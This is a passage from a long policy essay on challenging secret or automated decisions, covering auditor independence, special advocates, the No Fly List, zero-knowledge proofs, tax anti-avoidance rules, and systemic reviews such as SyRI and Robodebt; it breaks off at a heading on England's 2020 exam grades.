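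In December 2026 six large AI companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* explains that the accord behind this is self-regulatory. These auditors will monitor the safety of models, so they will not rule on a refused loan applicant's case. Someone would have to commission a similar audit of the lender.

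### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that hires its own auditor can get a favourable report even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a lender's system is borderline, and each auditor has a 70% chance of failing it. If the lender privately commissions five independent audits and publishes only the best, it has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting at least one pass. It could not hide the failures if it had to register each audit in advance and publish the result.

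Payment adds a second pressure, because an auditor who fails a client may lose next year's fee. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the real figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone. Rechecking an AI model is also harder than measuring a chimney's emissions again.

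Brundage and colleagues recommend exploring other ways to pay auditors, along with waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry and a body that audits the auditors. They also want to increase the number of auditors greatly and quickly without lowering standards. Those aims conflict in the short run, because the people who understand these systems best often work for the companies that build them.

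### Special advocates

Governments sometimes rely on evidence that they say would endanger sources or operations if the accused person saw it. Since 1997 British law has provided special advocates for some national security cases. A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who reads the secret evidence and attends a closed hearing from which the person and her own lawyers are excluded. The advocate can question witnesses and argue that the evidence is weak or that the government should disclose more of it.

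The advocate can talk freely with the person before reading the secret material, but generally needs the court's permission afterwards. Suppose the secret evidence is a report that a man met a bomb-maker in Sana'a on 12 June, but he was in hospital in another city that day and has the discharge papers. The advocate can point out that the report rests on one source, but can't ask the man where he was on 12 June, and the man has no reason to mention a hospital.

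In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements, had to be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. For example, a man with papers relevant to an allegation would produce them if the summary he was given included the date. If it mentioned only "contacts in Yemen", he probably wouldn't.

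American courts have considered a different arrangement, in which the person's own lawyer gets a security clearance and reads the evidence under a protective order. She already knows her client's story, which helps, but she can't tell him what she has read.

### The US No Fly List

The No Fly List bars people from flights to, from, within or over the United States. The government adds people it reasonably suspects of posing certain terrorist threats, a standard that doesn't require the threat to be likely. Until 2015 a traveller turned away at the airport could ask for a review, but the reply neither confirmed nor denied that he was on the list. If he went to court, the government showed its file to the judge but not to him.

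Thirteen Americans challenged this procedure in federal court in Oregon in *Latif v. Holder* (2014). One of them, the Marine Corps veteran Ayman Latif, was stuck in Egypt and lost $899 a month in disability benefits because he couldn't fly home for the required evaluations. The court held that the procedure denied the travellers due process. It said simple factual errors could easily go uncorrected because the standard for listing people was so low and they were given no notice of the reasons. The court described an earlier case in which the government had put a student on the list in 2004 through human error.

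The ruling entitled the plaintiffs to learn whether they were on the list, and why, in enough detail to respond. It left the government to design the procedure and suggested using unclassified summaries or lawyers with security clearances. The government could still withhold reasons in particular cases, subject to court review.

In 2015 the government chose to provide summaries. Travellers on the list now get a letter confirming their status and can ask for a second one, which names the criterion they meet and may summarise the evidence. They can reply before the head of the Transportation Security Administration makes the final decision. The government also told several plaintiffs that they were not on the list, after they had spent years trying to find out.

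The summaries varied widely. *Kashem v. Barr* (Fisher, 2019) describes the letters to the four men still suing. Three contained fairly detailed allegations, such as weapons training in Somalia. The fourth man learned only that the government had "concerns about the nature and purpose" of his travel to Yemen in 2010. All four disputed the reasons and none sent evidence, but the fourth could hardly have known what evidence would help.

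The appeals court upheld the procedure as applied to these men. Fisher wrote that listed people are presumptively entitled to all the reasons and the original evidence. The government may withhold a reason only if it is classified and truly affects national security, and only if no safe measure, such as a summary or a cleared lawyer, could reduce the unfairness. After reading the secret filings, the court accepted that a fuller summary was impossible. The record did not show that any of the men had a cleared lawyer. The court added that more disclosure would not have changed the outcome, since the government had generally told the men its reasons. That description fits the three detailed letters much better than the fourth.

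The men therefore won a stronger rule for future cases but received no further reasons, evidence or hearing themselves. None of them had been charged with a crime, and each had been unable to fly for more than nine years, according to their lawyers at the ACLU (2019).

Yonas Fikre alleges that FBI agents offered to help get him off the No Fly List if he informed on members of his mosque. The government removed him in 2016 and asked the courts to end his lawsuit, promising not to relist him based on the information it then had. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused because the promise didn't cover what would happen if he did the same things again. Fikre could continue his case, but he still didn't know which conduct had put him on the list. If his allegation is true, the secrecy that protects the list has also protected an abuse of it.

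US citizens and residents sent about 20,000 complaints to the travel redress programme between December 2021 and September 2023, and 289 of them concerned the terrorist watchlist, which includes the No Fly List. After review, the government removed 88 of these people, or 30%, from the watchlist, according to HSToday's *GAO*, which reports on an analysis by Congress's audit office. The figures don't show whether summaries helped, because they cover the whole watchlist and include no comparison with the years before 2015.

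The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB, 2025), a federal watchdog, recommended deadlines for these reviews and a study of whether to allow lawyers with security clearances. Intermediaries like the board may not be free to disclose much themselves. According to Just Security, its report gave almost no details about "mitigating information", probably meaning evidence that a person is not a threat, because agencies cited law enforcement concerns. Days after the recommendations, President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum. The risk of dismissal may make a watchdog slow to criticise the government.

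The fear of leaks has some basis. Fisher cites an earlier case in which military secrets got out even though only a limited number of lawyers saw sensitive material. But an agency's own staff can leak too, as Colombia's municipal officials did with the poverty score. Casper and colleagues suggest that AI companies' employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly try to recruit them.

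### Proving that a secret rule was applied

Cryptography can remove some of the need for trust. In 2017 Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed methods that would let a decision maker prove it had followed a fixed rule without revealing the rule. The lender, for example, could prove it had applied its rule, 3a + 4b ≥ 50, without disclosing the formula.

The lender first commits to the rule. It combines the numbers 3, 4 and 50 with a long random number, runs them through a hash function, and publishes the result, a short string that serves as a fingerprint. It can't later find a different rule with the same fingerprint. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the rule. Without it, if each weight were a whole number from 1 to 10 and the threshold one from 1 to 100, a computer could try all 10,000 possible rules in a moment.

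The lender then refuses an applicant whose file shows 6 months and 5 thousand. With the refusal, it sends a zero-knowledge proof, which mathematically demonstrates that a statement is true without revealing anything else. This one proves that the rule behind the published fingerprint refuses an applicant with 6 months and 5 thousand. She checks the proof with public software and learns neither the weights nor the threshold. If she has been in her job for 10 months, she also sees that the lender used the wrong figure.

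If every applicant checks against the same fingerprint, the lender can't secretly use a harsher rule for some of them. But someone who can submit 16 invented applications can still work out the approval cutoff.

The proof also doesn't show that the rule is good. If the lender had committed to a rule that took 20 points off everyone from a poor district, every refusal would still come with a valid proof. The lender could prove a further property, such as that the rule never uses race, but the district might stand in for race. Somebody has to decide which properties matter and whether tenure predicts repayment.

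An auditor could inspect the rule, test it against repayment records and put its fingerprint in her report. Applicants could then check that the lender had applied the rule she examined. Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to a system can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. The fingerprint would help with this problem because, if the lender changed its rule, the new fingerprint would not match the one in the report.

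The method suits a weighted sum, but proofs for large neural networks take far more computing than the decisions themselves. It also covers only what the software does. The lender could prove that its rule refuses a seasonal worker with 45 points, but a person would still have to judge whether her years of punctual payments justify an exception.

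## General anti-avoidance rules in tax law as a model

Tax rules are public, and the people with the most tax to save can pay experts to search them for gaps. An authority can keep its audit formula secret, but it has to tell people how much tax they owe. Many countries have therefore supplemented their precise rules with a published standard, the general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR), which cancels the tax benefit of an arrangement that obeys the letter of those rules but defeats their purpose. The IMF's *Introducing a General Anti-Avoidance Rule (GAAR)* (2016) says a GAAR should strike down "blatant, artificial or contrived arrangements" made for tax reasons.

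British judges once took a different view of tax avoidance. In 1929 Lord Clyde said that nobody had to arrange his affairs so that the tax authority could "put the largest possible shovel into his stores". The UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), quotes him in its *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020) as an example of the attitude that Parliament has rejected.

### Why a standard can deter what rules invite

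The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules and standards differ mainly in when somebody works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this in advance for a rule, such as a speed limit, while a court does it afterwards for a standard, such as a duty to drive carefully. Rules therefore cost more to write and less to apply. Suppose a rule costs 100,000 to write and 100 per case to apply, while a standard costs 10,000 to write and 1,000 per case to apply. The rule is cheaper once there are more than 100 cases (90,000/900), so rules are worth writing for common situations but usually not for rare ones.

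In 1999 the legal scholar David Weisbach pointed out that if a tax rule taxes a rare transaction too lightly, the transaction doesn't stay rare, because advisers find it and sell it to clients. Lawmakers then patch the rule, and the patch creates a new boundary for advisers to test. If a standard backs up the rules, lawmakers don't have to foresee every odd transaction, and advisers have less reason to look for gaps that a court may close.

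Levmore's *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law*, a reply to Weisbach, points out that anti-abuse rules work in only one direction. The tax authority can use them against a taxpayer who benefits from a badly drafted rule, but a taxpayer whom the same rule overcharges can't use them to get her money back.

### The British test

Part 5 of the UK's *Finance Act 2013* covers arrangements made since 17 July 2013. HMRC first checks whether an arrangement produces an advantage in one of the taxes covered, such as paying less, paying later or getting a larger refund. It measures the advantage by comparing the arrangement with what the taxpayer would most likely have done otherwise.

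The next test is whether it would be reasonable to conclude that the advantage was the main purpose, or one of the main purposes. This test is objective, so HMRC needn't prove what the taxpayer was thinking, and it is meant to be easy to meet.

Most of the filtering happens at the last step, which asks whether the arrangement is abusive. It is abusive if it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. A judge who thinks a scheme is unreasonable must still find for the taxpayer if sensible people could disagree. But HMRC says that nobody can defend a scheme by arguing that tax is theft, or by taking the much more common view that taxpayers may exploit drafting mistakes.

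The Act lists three considerations: whether the results fit the principles and policy behind the tax provisions, whether the steps are contrived or abnormal, and whether the arrangement is meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law. A tax loss far larger than the real loss may also suggest abuse, unless Parliament expected it. If the arrangement follows an established practice that HMRC had accepted, that suggests it is not abusive.

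If the taxpayer appeals, HMRC must get an opinion from the GAAR Advisory Panel, a group of tax specialists from outside HMRC, before it can make a final decision to apply the rule. Three members consider the case and give an opinion that isn't binding, but a court must take it into account. HMRC has to prove the abuse. If it succeeds, it taxes the taxpayer as if they had carried out the most likely ordinary transaction, which need not be the one with the highest tax. For arrangements made since September 2016, the taxpayer also pays a penalty of 60% of the tax advantage.

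### A £5 million reward in gold

The GAAR Advisory Panel's *Opinion Notice* (2017) shows how the abuse test works. In 2015 a company wanted to give about £5 million to Mr Y, its only director and shareholder. He would have owed income tax if the company had paid him a bonus, or if it had paid the money into an employee trust that then lent it to him, because Parliament had closed that second route in 2011.

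The company instead promised to pay a trust £5 million within ten years. It agreed to fund the purchase of £5 million of gold for Mr Y, who in return took over the company's promise to the trust. Mr Y immediately sold the gold back to the dealer and used the proceeds to settle most of the company's bill, so the company owed him about £5 million.

The gold mattered because the 2011 law reduced the taxable value of certain assets by whatever the employee gave in exchange. On the taxpayers' reading, Mr Y had given a £5 million promise for £5 million of gold, so the taxable amount was zero. The company also claimed an immediate deduction for the cost.

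The panel had to assume that tax was a main purpose, so it considered only whether the scheme was reasonable.

- **Policy:** The 2011 law was meant to tax money that employers make available to employees, even as loans. The scheme gave Mr Y the use of £5 million untaxed.
- **Contrived steps:** With cash in place of gold, everyone would have been in much the same position, apart from the dealing fees. It was also abnormal for an employee to fund his employer's trust.
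- **Shortcoming:** One part of the relief excluded transactions connected with tax avoidance. A parallel part, which the scheme used, lacked those words.
- **Other signs:** A gap between the taxable and economic amounts carried little weight, because the law deliberately taxes loans that people must repay. There was no accepted practice to consider.

The panel concluded that neither entering into the scheme nor carrying it out was reasonable. It thought the most likely ordinary alternative was a loan from the trust, which would have been taxable.

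Another gold scheme failed under ordinary tax law, according to the trade magazine Tax Journal, so a tribunal never had to apply the GAAR to it.

### Deans Knight and the Canadian test

Canada's rule applies if there was a tax benefit, the benefit came from an avoidance transaction, and the result was abusive. Until 2024, an avoidance transaction was one whose primary purpose was to reduce tax. Such a transaction was abusive if it defeated the "object, spirit and purpose" of the provisions it relied on, as Suarez (2023) explains in *Implications of Supreme Court's decision in Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada*.

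The leading recent case began with Forbes Medi-Tech, a drug company with about $90 million in unused losses and other deductions but no profits to set them against. EY's *Supreme Court of Canada applies GAAR in Deans Knight* (2023) explains that Canadian law restricts the use of past losses after somebody acquires control of a company. Without this restriction, profitable businesses could buy failed ones for their losses. Control here normally means having enough votes to elect the board.

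The investment firm Matco paid $3 million for a debt that it could convert into most of Forbes's equity but only 35% of the votes. Forbes moved its old business elsewhere. A contract then kept Forbes from doing much without Matco's consent while Matco looked for a new business that could use Forbes's past losses. The shell, renamed Deans Knight, raised $100 million from investors, bought corporate bonds and used the old losses to offset its profits. The tax authority disallowed nearly $65 million in losses and other credits, according to the journalist Cristin Schmitz's *Supreme Court of Canada upholds taxman's GAAR crackdown* (2023).

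Matco never had a majority of the votes, so the company had obeyed the loss restriction as written. When the case reached the Supreme Court, the parties disputed only whether the company had abused the restriction. In 2023 the Court ruled against the company by seven votes to one. It held that the restriction was meant to stop unrelated buyers from using a company's losses to shelter income from a different business, and that the contract had given Matco the equivalent of control without a majority of the votes. York University's *The GAAR applied* (2023) concludes that the general anti-avoidance rule will probably apply whenever a taxpayer achieves the functional equivalent of what a provision aims to prevent.

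Justice Côté dissented in *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023), according to the Supreme Court of Canada's summary. She thought Parliament had deliberately chosen a clear test based on votes. Her objection is serious, because a precise line is useful only if people can rely on it. But the company had bargained away almost everything that the votes normally protect.

In 2024 Canada made its general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) easier to apply. A tax benefit now need only be one of a transaction's main purposes, and a lack of economic substance points towards abuse. EY also lists a new preamble, more time for the tax authority to reassess, and a 25% penalty with some exceptions.

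American law puts much more weight on economics. Congress wrote the courts' economic substance doctrine into statute in 2010.

| | UK | Canada since 2024 | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of purpose | Tax advantage is a main purpose | Tax benefit is a main purpose | Taxpayer needs a substantial purpose other than federal income tax |
| Deciding question | Could anyone reasonably see it as reasonable? | Does it defeat the purpose of the provisions? | Did it also meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position? |
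| Penalty | 60% of the advantage | 25% of the benefit, with exceptions | 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if undisclosed |

The gold purchase would probably fail the American test, since it changed almost nothing except Mr Y's tax. But the test can give the wrong result where lawmakers want people to do something unprofitable, such as build housing that would not be profitable without a tax credit. Choi (2019) says in *The Substantive Canons of Tax Law* that the traditional American doctrines weigh the facts but ignore the statute at issue. Some judges consider the statute anyway, which makes the results inconsistent.

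### How often authorities use these rules, and whether they work

Few cases under the British general anti-abuse rule (GAAR) reach its advisory panel. Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) counted 19 published opinions in about nine years, at least 80% of them about contrived ways of paying employees. In January 2026 the panel rejected an inheritance tax scheme that used gifts of shares to an employee trust, according to *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 30 January 2026* (2026). In court, HMRC may argue the GAAR only as a fallback, as it did in a 2023 tribunal case whose decision The National Archives published.

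Using a gap in tax law is not always abusive. The GAAR panel had issued nearly two dozen opinions before it issued one in a taxpayer's favour, as Tax Journal's *Reasonable to avoid s 455 but is it an unreasonable charge* reported. In that case, a company had lent money to its director and would have owed tax if he didn't repay it, so a subsidiary lent him the money to do so. According to Tax Journal's *GAAR panel delivers first opinion in favour of taxpayer*, the panel saw a possible gap in the law but no contrived steps. Tax might still fall due on the new loans, and no value had escaped income tax.

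Courts in other countries apply such rules directly. In November 2026, Australia's High Court unanimously upheld the use of the country's general anti-avoidance rule against a family trust's sale of Billabong shares to a pension fund (Santhebennur, 2026, *Billabong co-founder loses Part IVA appeal in Merchant case*).

A small number of cases could mean that the rule deters people or that officials are reluctant to use it. The penalty gives a rough idea of how much the rule deters. Suppose a scheme would save 100 in tax. If the only risk is having to pay the 100, the scheme is worth trying at almost any chance of success, ignoring fees and interest. With Britain's 60% penalty, it is worth trying only if the chance of losing under the GAAR is below 62.5% (1/1.6). With Canada's 25% penalty, the figure is 80% (1/1.25). Neither penalty will deter many people who expect to escape notice. The British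 penalty also applies only if the GAAR itself defeats the scheme, according to HMRC's *Information about the general anti-abuse rule* (2022).

Studies have found less avoidance after countries adopt general anti-avoidance rules. Leung, Richardson and Taylor (2019), in *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance*, examined 517 Chinese firms between 2006 and 2010 and found that avoidance fell after China introduced its rule in 2008. But China also consolidated its tax law at the time, and they attribute the fall to both changes. Cross-country studies also link such rules to less avoidance by firms, although a government that adopts one may be getting stricter in other ways.

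The British evidence is weaker. In 2023 a minister called the GAAR an important deterrent and cited a fall in tax lost to schemes sold mainly to individuals, from £1.5 billion in 2005–06 to £0.4 billion in 2020–21. The GAAR didn't exist for the first half of that period. She had been asked how many GAAR penalties HMRC had issued within a certain range, but she gave no number in her answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Unpaid Taxes* (2023).

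### Uncertainty, discretion and retroactive effect

A vague standard can deter honest people from using reliefs that lawmakers want them to use. The double reasonableness test limits this risk, and HMRC publishes guidance with worked examples. The guidance also protects people who take odd-looking steps to avoid being taxed on more than they actually gained.

Taxpayers can get more certainty from an advance ruling, in which the tax authority commits itself before the transaction. The British GAAR has no such system. But if a taxpayer discloses everything relevant and HMRC clears the transaction under another provision, HMRC can't use the GAAR to undo that clearance. Advance clearance helps a company planning a large merger much more than someone with a few hundred pounds at stake.

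Critics also worry that the panel could be too friendly to HMRC, whose commissioners appoint it. Tax Research UK's *The new general anti-abuse rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) raised the opposite concern, that members from the tax profession would tolerate too much avoidance. The panel's record of opinions against taxpayers doesn't support that concern, but it doesn't prove the panel is fair either, because HMRC chooses which cases to send.

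Courts settle much of a standard's meaning only after people have acted, so they may feel that the law has changed retroactively. The British Act reduces this problem by allowing earlier arrangements to be considered only where they help the taxpayer. Canada was less careful, enacting its changes on 20 June 2024 but applying most of them from 1 January, according to Doane Grant Thornton's *Significant changes to GAAR* (2024). It did not backdate the penalty.

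In January 2026, India's Supreme Court allowed officials to use the country's general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) to deny treaty benefits to the investment firm Tiger Global, according to India Briefing's *Tiger Global India Tax Case Explained* (2026). India then amended the rule to protect investments made before April 2017. Vasudevan, Vasudevan and Hotwani (2026), in *India's GAAR grandfathering of legacy investments*, say questions remain about how the Court's interpretation applies.

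### Applying a purpose standard to automated decisions

The security expert Bruce Schneier compares legal loopholes to vulnerabilities in code and describes tax advisers as hackers of the tax code. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which examines ways around the EU's AI Act, cites his comparison. The comparison doesn't establish that a general anti-avoidance rule would work for loans or benefits, so applying one to the lender below is an inference from the tax cases.

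Suppose the lender publishes its rule, 3a + 4b ≥ 50, along with a standard under which it will disregard any arrangement that no one could reasonably regard as a reasonable way to meet the rule. The applicant with 5 months in her job and 5 thousand saved again reaches 50 by counting her trial period, which brings her to 6.8 months, and borrowing 2.4 thousand from a relative for the week of the inspection.

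Both steps help her get the loan and are plainly meant to. But sensible people could disagree about whether a trial period counts as employment, so she keeps the 6.8 months. The borrowed money is harder to defend, because the lender looks at savings to see whether a borrower can keep up repayments, and money that leaves a week later is no evidence of that. The lender removes the borrowed money and calculates 3 × 6.8 + 4 × 5 = 40.4, so it refuses her.

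Unlike a higher bar, an anti-avoidance rule doesn't require honest applicants to raise their figures. If the lender catches 60% of applicants who pass off borrowed savings as their own, a loan worth 3 units of effort is worth only 1.2 on average to someone who cheats. That much effort adds 6 points, so only people with true scores of at least 44 would try, compared with 35 before. The lender could leave the bar at 50 and tolerate the few who get through. This assumes that it rarely mistakes honest savings for borrowed ones.

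A general anti-avoidance rule also assumes that the tax rule being avoided has a purpose. Tax officials can look for that purpose in parliamentary debates, though HMRC admits that the policy is sometimes unclear even then. A lender's machine-learning model may give weight to the hour at which someone applies only because the hour predicted repayment in the training data. Nobody can say what conduct would defeat the purpose of that weight. The lender would have to explain each important feature before it could accuse an applicant of abusing that feature. A private company should also have to publish those explanations in advance, since it could otherwise invent a purpose to justify a refusal.

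Volume is another obstacle, because the British panel has handled a few cases a year, whereas a lender may decide thousands of applications a week. Following Kaplow's argument, the lender could keep the standard for unusual cases and write a specific rule for common tricks, such as a requirement to ask where large recent deposits came from. For schemes that many people use, it could copy the British procedure of applying one panel opinion to equivalent arrangements. If 500 applicants rent savings from the same website, a panel could judge the service once, but each applicant would still need a chance to show that her money came from somewhere else.

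The lender might save time by asking a language model to apply the standard, but the model could be less predictable than the rule. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) used an AI model to audit 37,286 moderation decisions on the Reddit forum r/AskReddit under three versions of the same rules. The paper's measure of ambiguity was 18.2% with headings alone, 8.8% with brief descriptions, and 7.4% with the full text, which included exceptions and worked examples. The experiment didn't test a purpose standard, but it suggests that a one-sentence standard would leave a model a lot of room for interpretation, and that published examples like HMRC's would help.

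The model's instructions also affect how it applies a purpose standard. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adapts lawyers' methods of interpretation into instructions for AI. Under one instruction, the model keeps to the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at the intention behind them. It could then hardly apply a purpose standard, since it might treat any money in the account as savings. Under another, the model applies general terms broadly and might disallow a wedding gift as an "arrangement".

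If the model is perfectly consistent and applicants can ask it in advance whether an arrangement passes, they can keep adjusting the arrangement until it does, as they could with a fixed rule. Lawsky (2024), in *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations*, warns of a similar risk in tax, where putting the law into a form that computers can analyse may help people with little expertise develop and defend abusive shelters. An advance ruling from the lender should therefore require a real identity and the full facts, and should cover only the case described.

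A person refused under the standard needs a right to appeal to a human, or the lender's defence against gaming will remove her ability to contest the decision. The lender should tell her which step it disregarded and why, and it should have to prove the abuse. Both sides can be wrong about purpose, and she may have evidence that was not available to the software, such as a letter from the relative confirming that the money was a gift.

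The lender should also let applicants invoke the standard, unlike the tax rules, which only the tax authority can invoke. The seasonal worker scores 45, but her years of punctual payments may show the reliability that job tenure is supposed to measure. If the lender can disregard a score of 50 because it misrepresents the applicant, she should be able to ask the lender to disregard her 45 for the same reason.

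## Challenging the whole system instead of single decisions

Systemic contestation is a challenge to how a system decides in general, such as to its rule, data or error rate. If a lender makes an exception for a seasonal worker, its rule stays the same, and the next seasonal worker has to argue the point again. The first worker could instead challenge the weight the rule gives to job tenure.

Automation strengthens the case for challenging whole systems. American agencies traditionally set policy through public rulemaking and applied it in individual hearings. Citron (2008) argues in *Technological Due Process* that automated systems combine the two. A programmer who decides how software counts a career break sets policy for everybody, and a hearing about one refusal is a poor place to debate that policy.

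### Sampling decisions at random

Appeals give a distorted picture of how well a system works. Suppose the office in the earlier example, which refuses 10,000 people a year, is wrong about 1,000 of them. Before the surge, 400 of 1,000 appeals were sound, or 40%. Afterwards, 480 of 5,000 were sound, or 9.6%. A manager who looked only at appeals might think the office had improved greatly, although its refusals were as bad as before.

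A reviewer who picks refusals at random doesn't have this problem. If she checks 400 and finds that 10% are wrong, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/400) = 0.029,

or about 3 percentage points. The number of appeals doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,000 baseless ones would leave the estimate unchanged. The 520 wrongly refused people who never appealed are as likely to be in the sample as anyone else.

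The sample is much less informative about small groups. If seasonal workers make up 1 in 100 refusals, it will include about four of them. The reviewer could sample another 100 refusals from that group, which would give its error rate to within 10 percentage points at worst. She also has to contact the people she samples, because she can't detect a clerk's mistake from the file alone.

### Douek's argument about content moderation

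Douek (2022) argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that regulators wrongly treat a platform's moderation as a series of small court cases and respond to mistakes by giving users more notice, reasons and appeals. Douek says this produces "accountability theatre" because the important choices come before anyone reports or removes a post.

Early in the pandemic, for example, Facebook's enforcement of its ban on mask advertisements also removed posts by volunteers who were making masks. Looser enforcement would have spared them but let through more sellers of counterfeit masks. An appeal can restore one volunteer's post, but it can't settle whether the platform should risk removing more volunteers' posts or allowing more counterfeit sellers.

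Appeals also come from an unrepresentative group. Douek told Hendrix (2022) on *The Sunday Show* that Facebook's Oversight Board received 20 times as many appeals from people whose own posts had been removed as from people who wanted someone else's post removed. People care more about their own posts, so the ratio doesn't show that Facebook wrongly removes posts 20 times as often as it wrongly leaves them up.

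Douek would require platforms to publish yearly moderation plans, submit to audits, let users combine their complaints, and keep lobbyists and growth teams away from enforcement decisions. Douek says there is no evidence that more process in individual cases makes moderation more accurate. That is a fair challenge, but the alternatives need evidence too, and the best available test of one of them had discouraging results.

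### Random review of veterans' appeals

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals rules on disputed claims for benefits, mostly disability compensation. For nearly 15 years it picked 5–10% of its draft decisions at random and sent them to a team of specialist lawyers. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before issuing the decision.

Random selection of cases for extra review created a natural experiment. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2020) found that the cases with the extra review fared no better than the rest. A companion study of nearly 600,000 cases, *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019), found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals, and concluded that this was "likely by design". The programme was responsible for both correcting errors and producing the board's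 accuracy figure, and every error it recorded lowered that figure.

The board told Congress that 91–95% of its decisions were accurate, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019). Yet when the team found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed, the decision came back to the board nearly three-quarters of the time. Veterans with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so this isn't the error rate for all decisions, but it suggests that the team's standard was very lenient.

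Random selection stops complainants from steering a review, but the agency can still steer it by deciding what counts as an error. Ames, who once ran the programme, and his colleagues conclude that accuracy needs outside intervention and oversight by the people affected, as well as internal management. In 2023 the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the board was still sampling drafts but had not fully assessed the causes of its common errors.

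### What a hearing does that a statistic cannot

An office's low error rate, such as 3%, doesn't help the people whose cases it got wrong. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials had to give welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. Hearings can improve accuracy, but many people would want one even if a statistical method were equally accurate, because they think an official who takes away their income owes them an answer.

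Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, replies to Douek that individual decisions are part of the system, so a systemic approach has no reason to discard them. She adds that audits and yearly plans can become theatre too, citing Ethan Bernstein's finding that factory workers hid more of what they did when they were watched more closely. The case of the veterans' board supports her point. She also thinks it is dangerous to let a government agency police the "quality" of speech moderation, but this objection applies much less to decisions about loans or benefits.

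But a hearing has little value to someone who can't use it. In *The New Due Process*, Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) describe American state courts where banks, debt buyers and landlords use lawyers to sue people who have none, many of whom never respond. They would keep the hearing but have judges draw out the relevant facts, and have courts monitor and reduce errors across all their cases. They find some support in a 2011 Supreme Court ruling about a father facing jail over unpaid child support. It held that he had no right to a free lawyer, but that the lower court had to make up for that in other ways, such as by asking whether he could pay.

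### SyRI in the Netherlands

SyRI was a Dutch government system that linked records on work, tax, housing, benefits and more to flag people for fraud investigations. It gave points for each risk indicator, with more for rarer ones, and flagged cases that reached a threshold. The government refused to show even the judges the indicators or the model, arguing that citizens who knew them could adjust their conduct.

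The Hague District Court (2020) let four civil society groups challenge the law behind SyRI, and a trade union federation joined them. It turned away two writers who sued as individuals, because they could not show a concrete link between their own lives and SyRI's data processing. They had little way of showing one, since the law did not require the government to tell people that SyRI had used their data. The groups could act for the public without showing that SyRI had flagged anyone in particular.

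The claimants didn't need to know the details of the model either. The court held that the law violated the right to private life because nobody could verify how the system worked or whether it was biased, so the government's secrecy counted against it. The court left open the possibility that other safeguards could make up for the secrecy, and it criticised the lack of independent review before each project.

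The ruling left the SyRI provisions without legal force, and the government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups. But individuals received no money or explanation. The court refused to order the release of the risk models. It also refused to order the destruction of all the data, because it thought that depended too much on individual circumstances. People who wanted to game the model learned little beyond its general structure.

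The British government has made the same argument about gaming. Sinclair, a researcher at the Public Law Project, writes that the Home Office refused to publish details of a tool for sorting visa applications. The government suspended the tool after a legal challenge over its alleged use of nationality, which applicants can't change to get a better score.

### Robodebt in Australia

People who received Robodebt notices could challenge their own debts at a tribunal, and many won. The Canberra Times reports that in 431 cases the tribunal was not satisfied that debts based on averaged income were accurate, while in 114 it accepted averaging. The department kept using the method despite losing about four-fifths of these cases. A minister from the rival party, who later responded to the royal commission, said the government could have appealed or changed its policy but did neither (Department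 of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*).

An official in charge of appeals told the commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 of the tribunal's decisions each year, according to The New Daily (2023). That is about 33 decisions per person a year. A random sample of 30 rulings on averaging would almost certainly have revealed the pattern. Other people with debts couldn't easily find the pattern because the tribunal didn't publish its first-level rulings.

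The scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and there was roughly one of these rulings for every 700 of them. To win, people had to realise that the department had averaged their income, and often had to find old payslips. They didn't know that government lawyers had advised internally in 2014 that averaging would be unlawful.

Court cases were slow to produce a general ruling partly because the government could cancel a claimant's debt, as it did after one woman sued in the Federal Court in 2019. A second test case, backed by Victoria's legal aid service, led the government to concede in November that year. A class action, in which one case covers everyone with the same claim, then brought refunds and a first round of compensation, paid in 2022.

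The royal commission then found documents that the government had not handed over during that case. According to a timeline by the claimants' law firm, reproduced by North Coast Voices, these showed that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. The claimants reopened the settlement, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. A court approved this in June 2026, about ten years after the first tribunal defeats. The scheme has now cost the government over A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

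### England's exam grades in 2020

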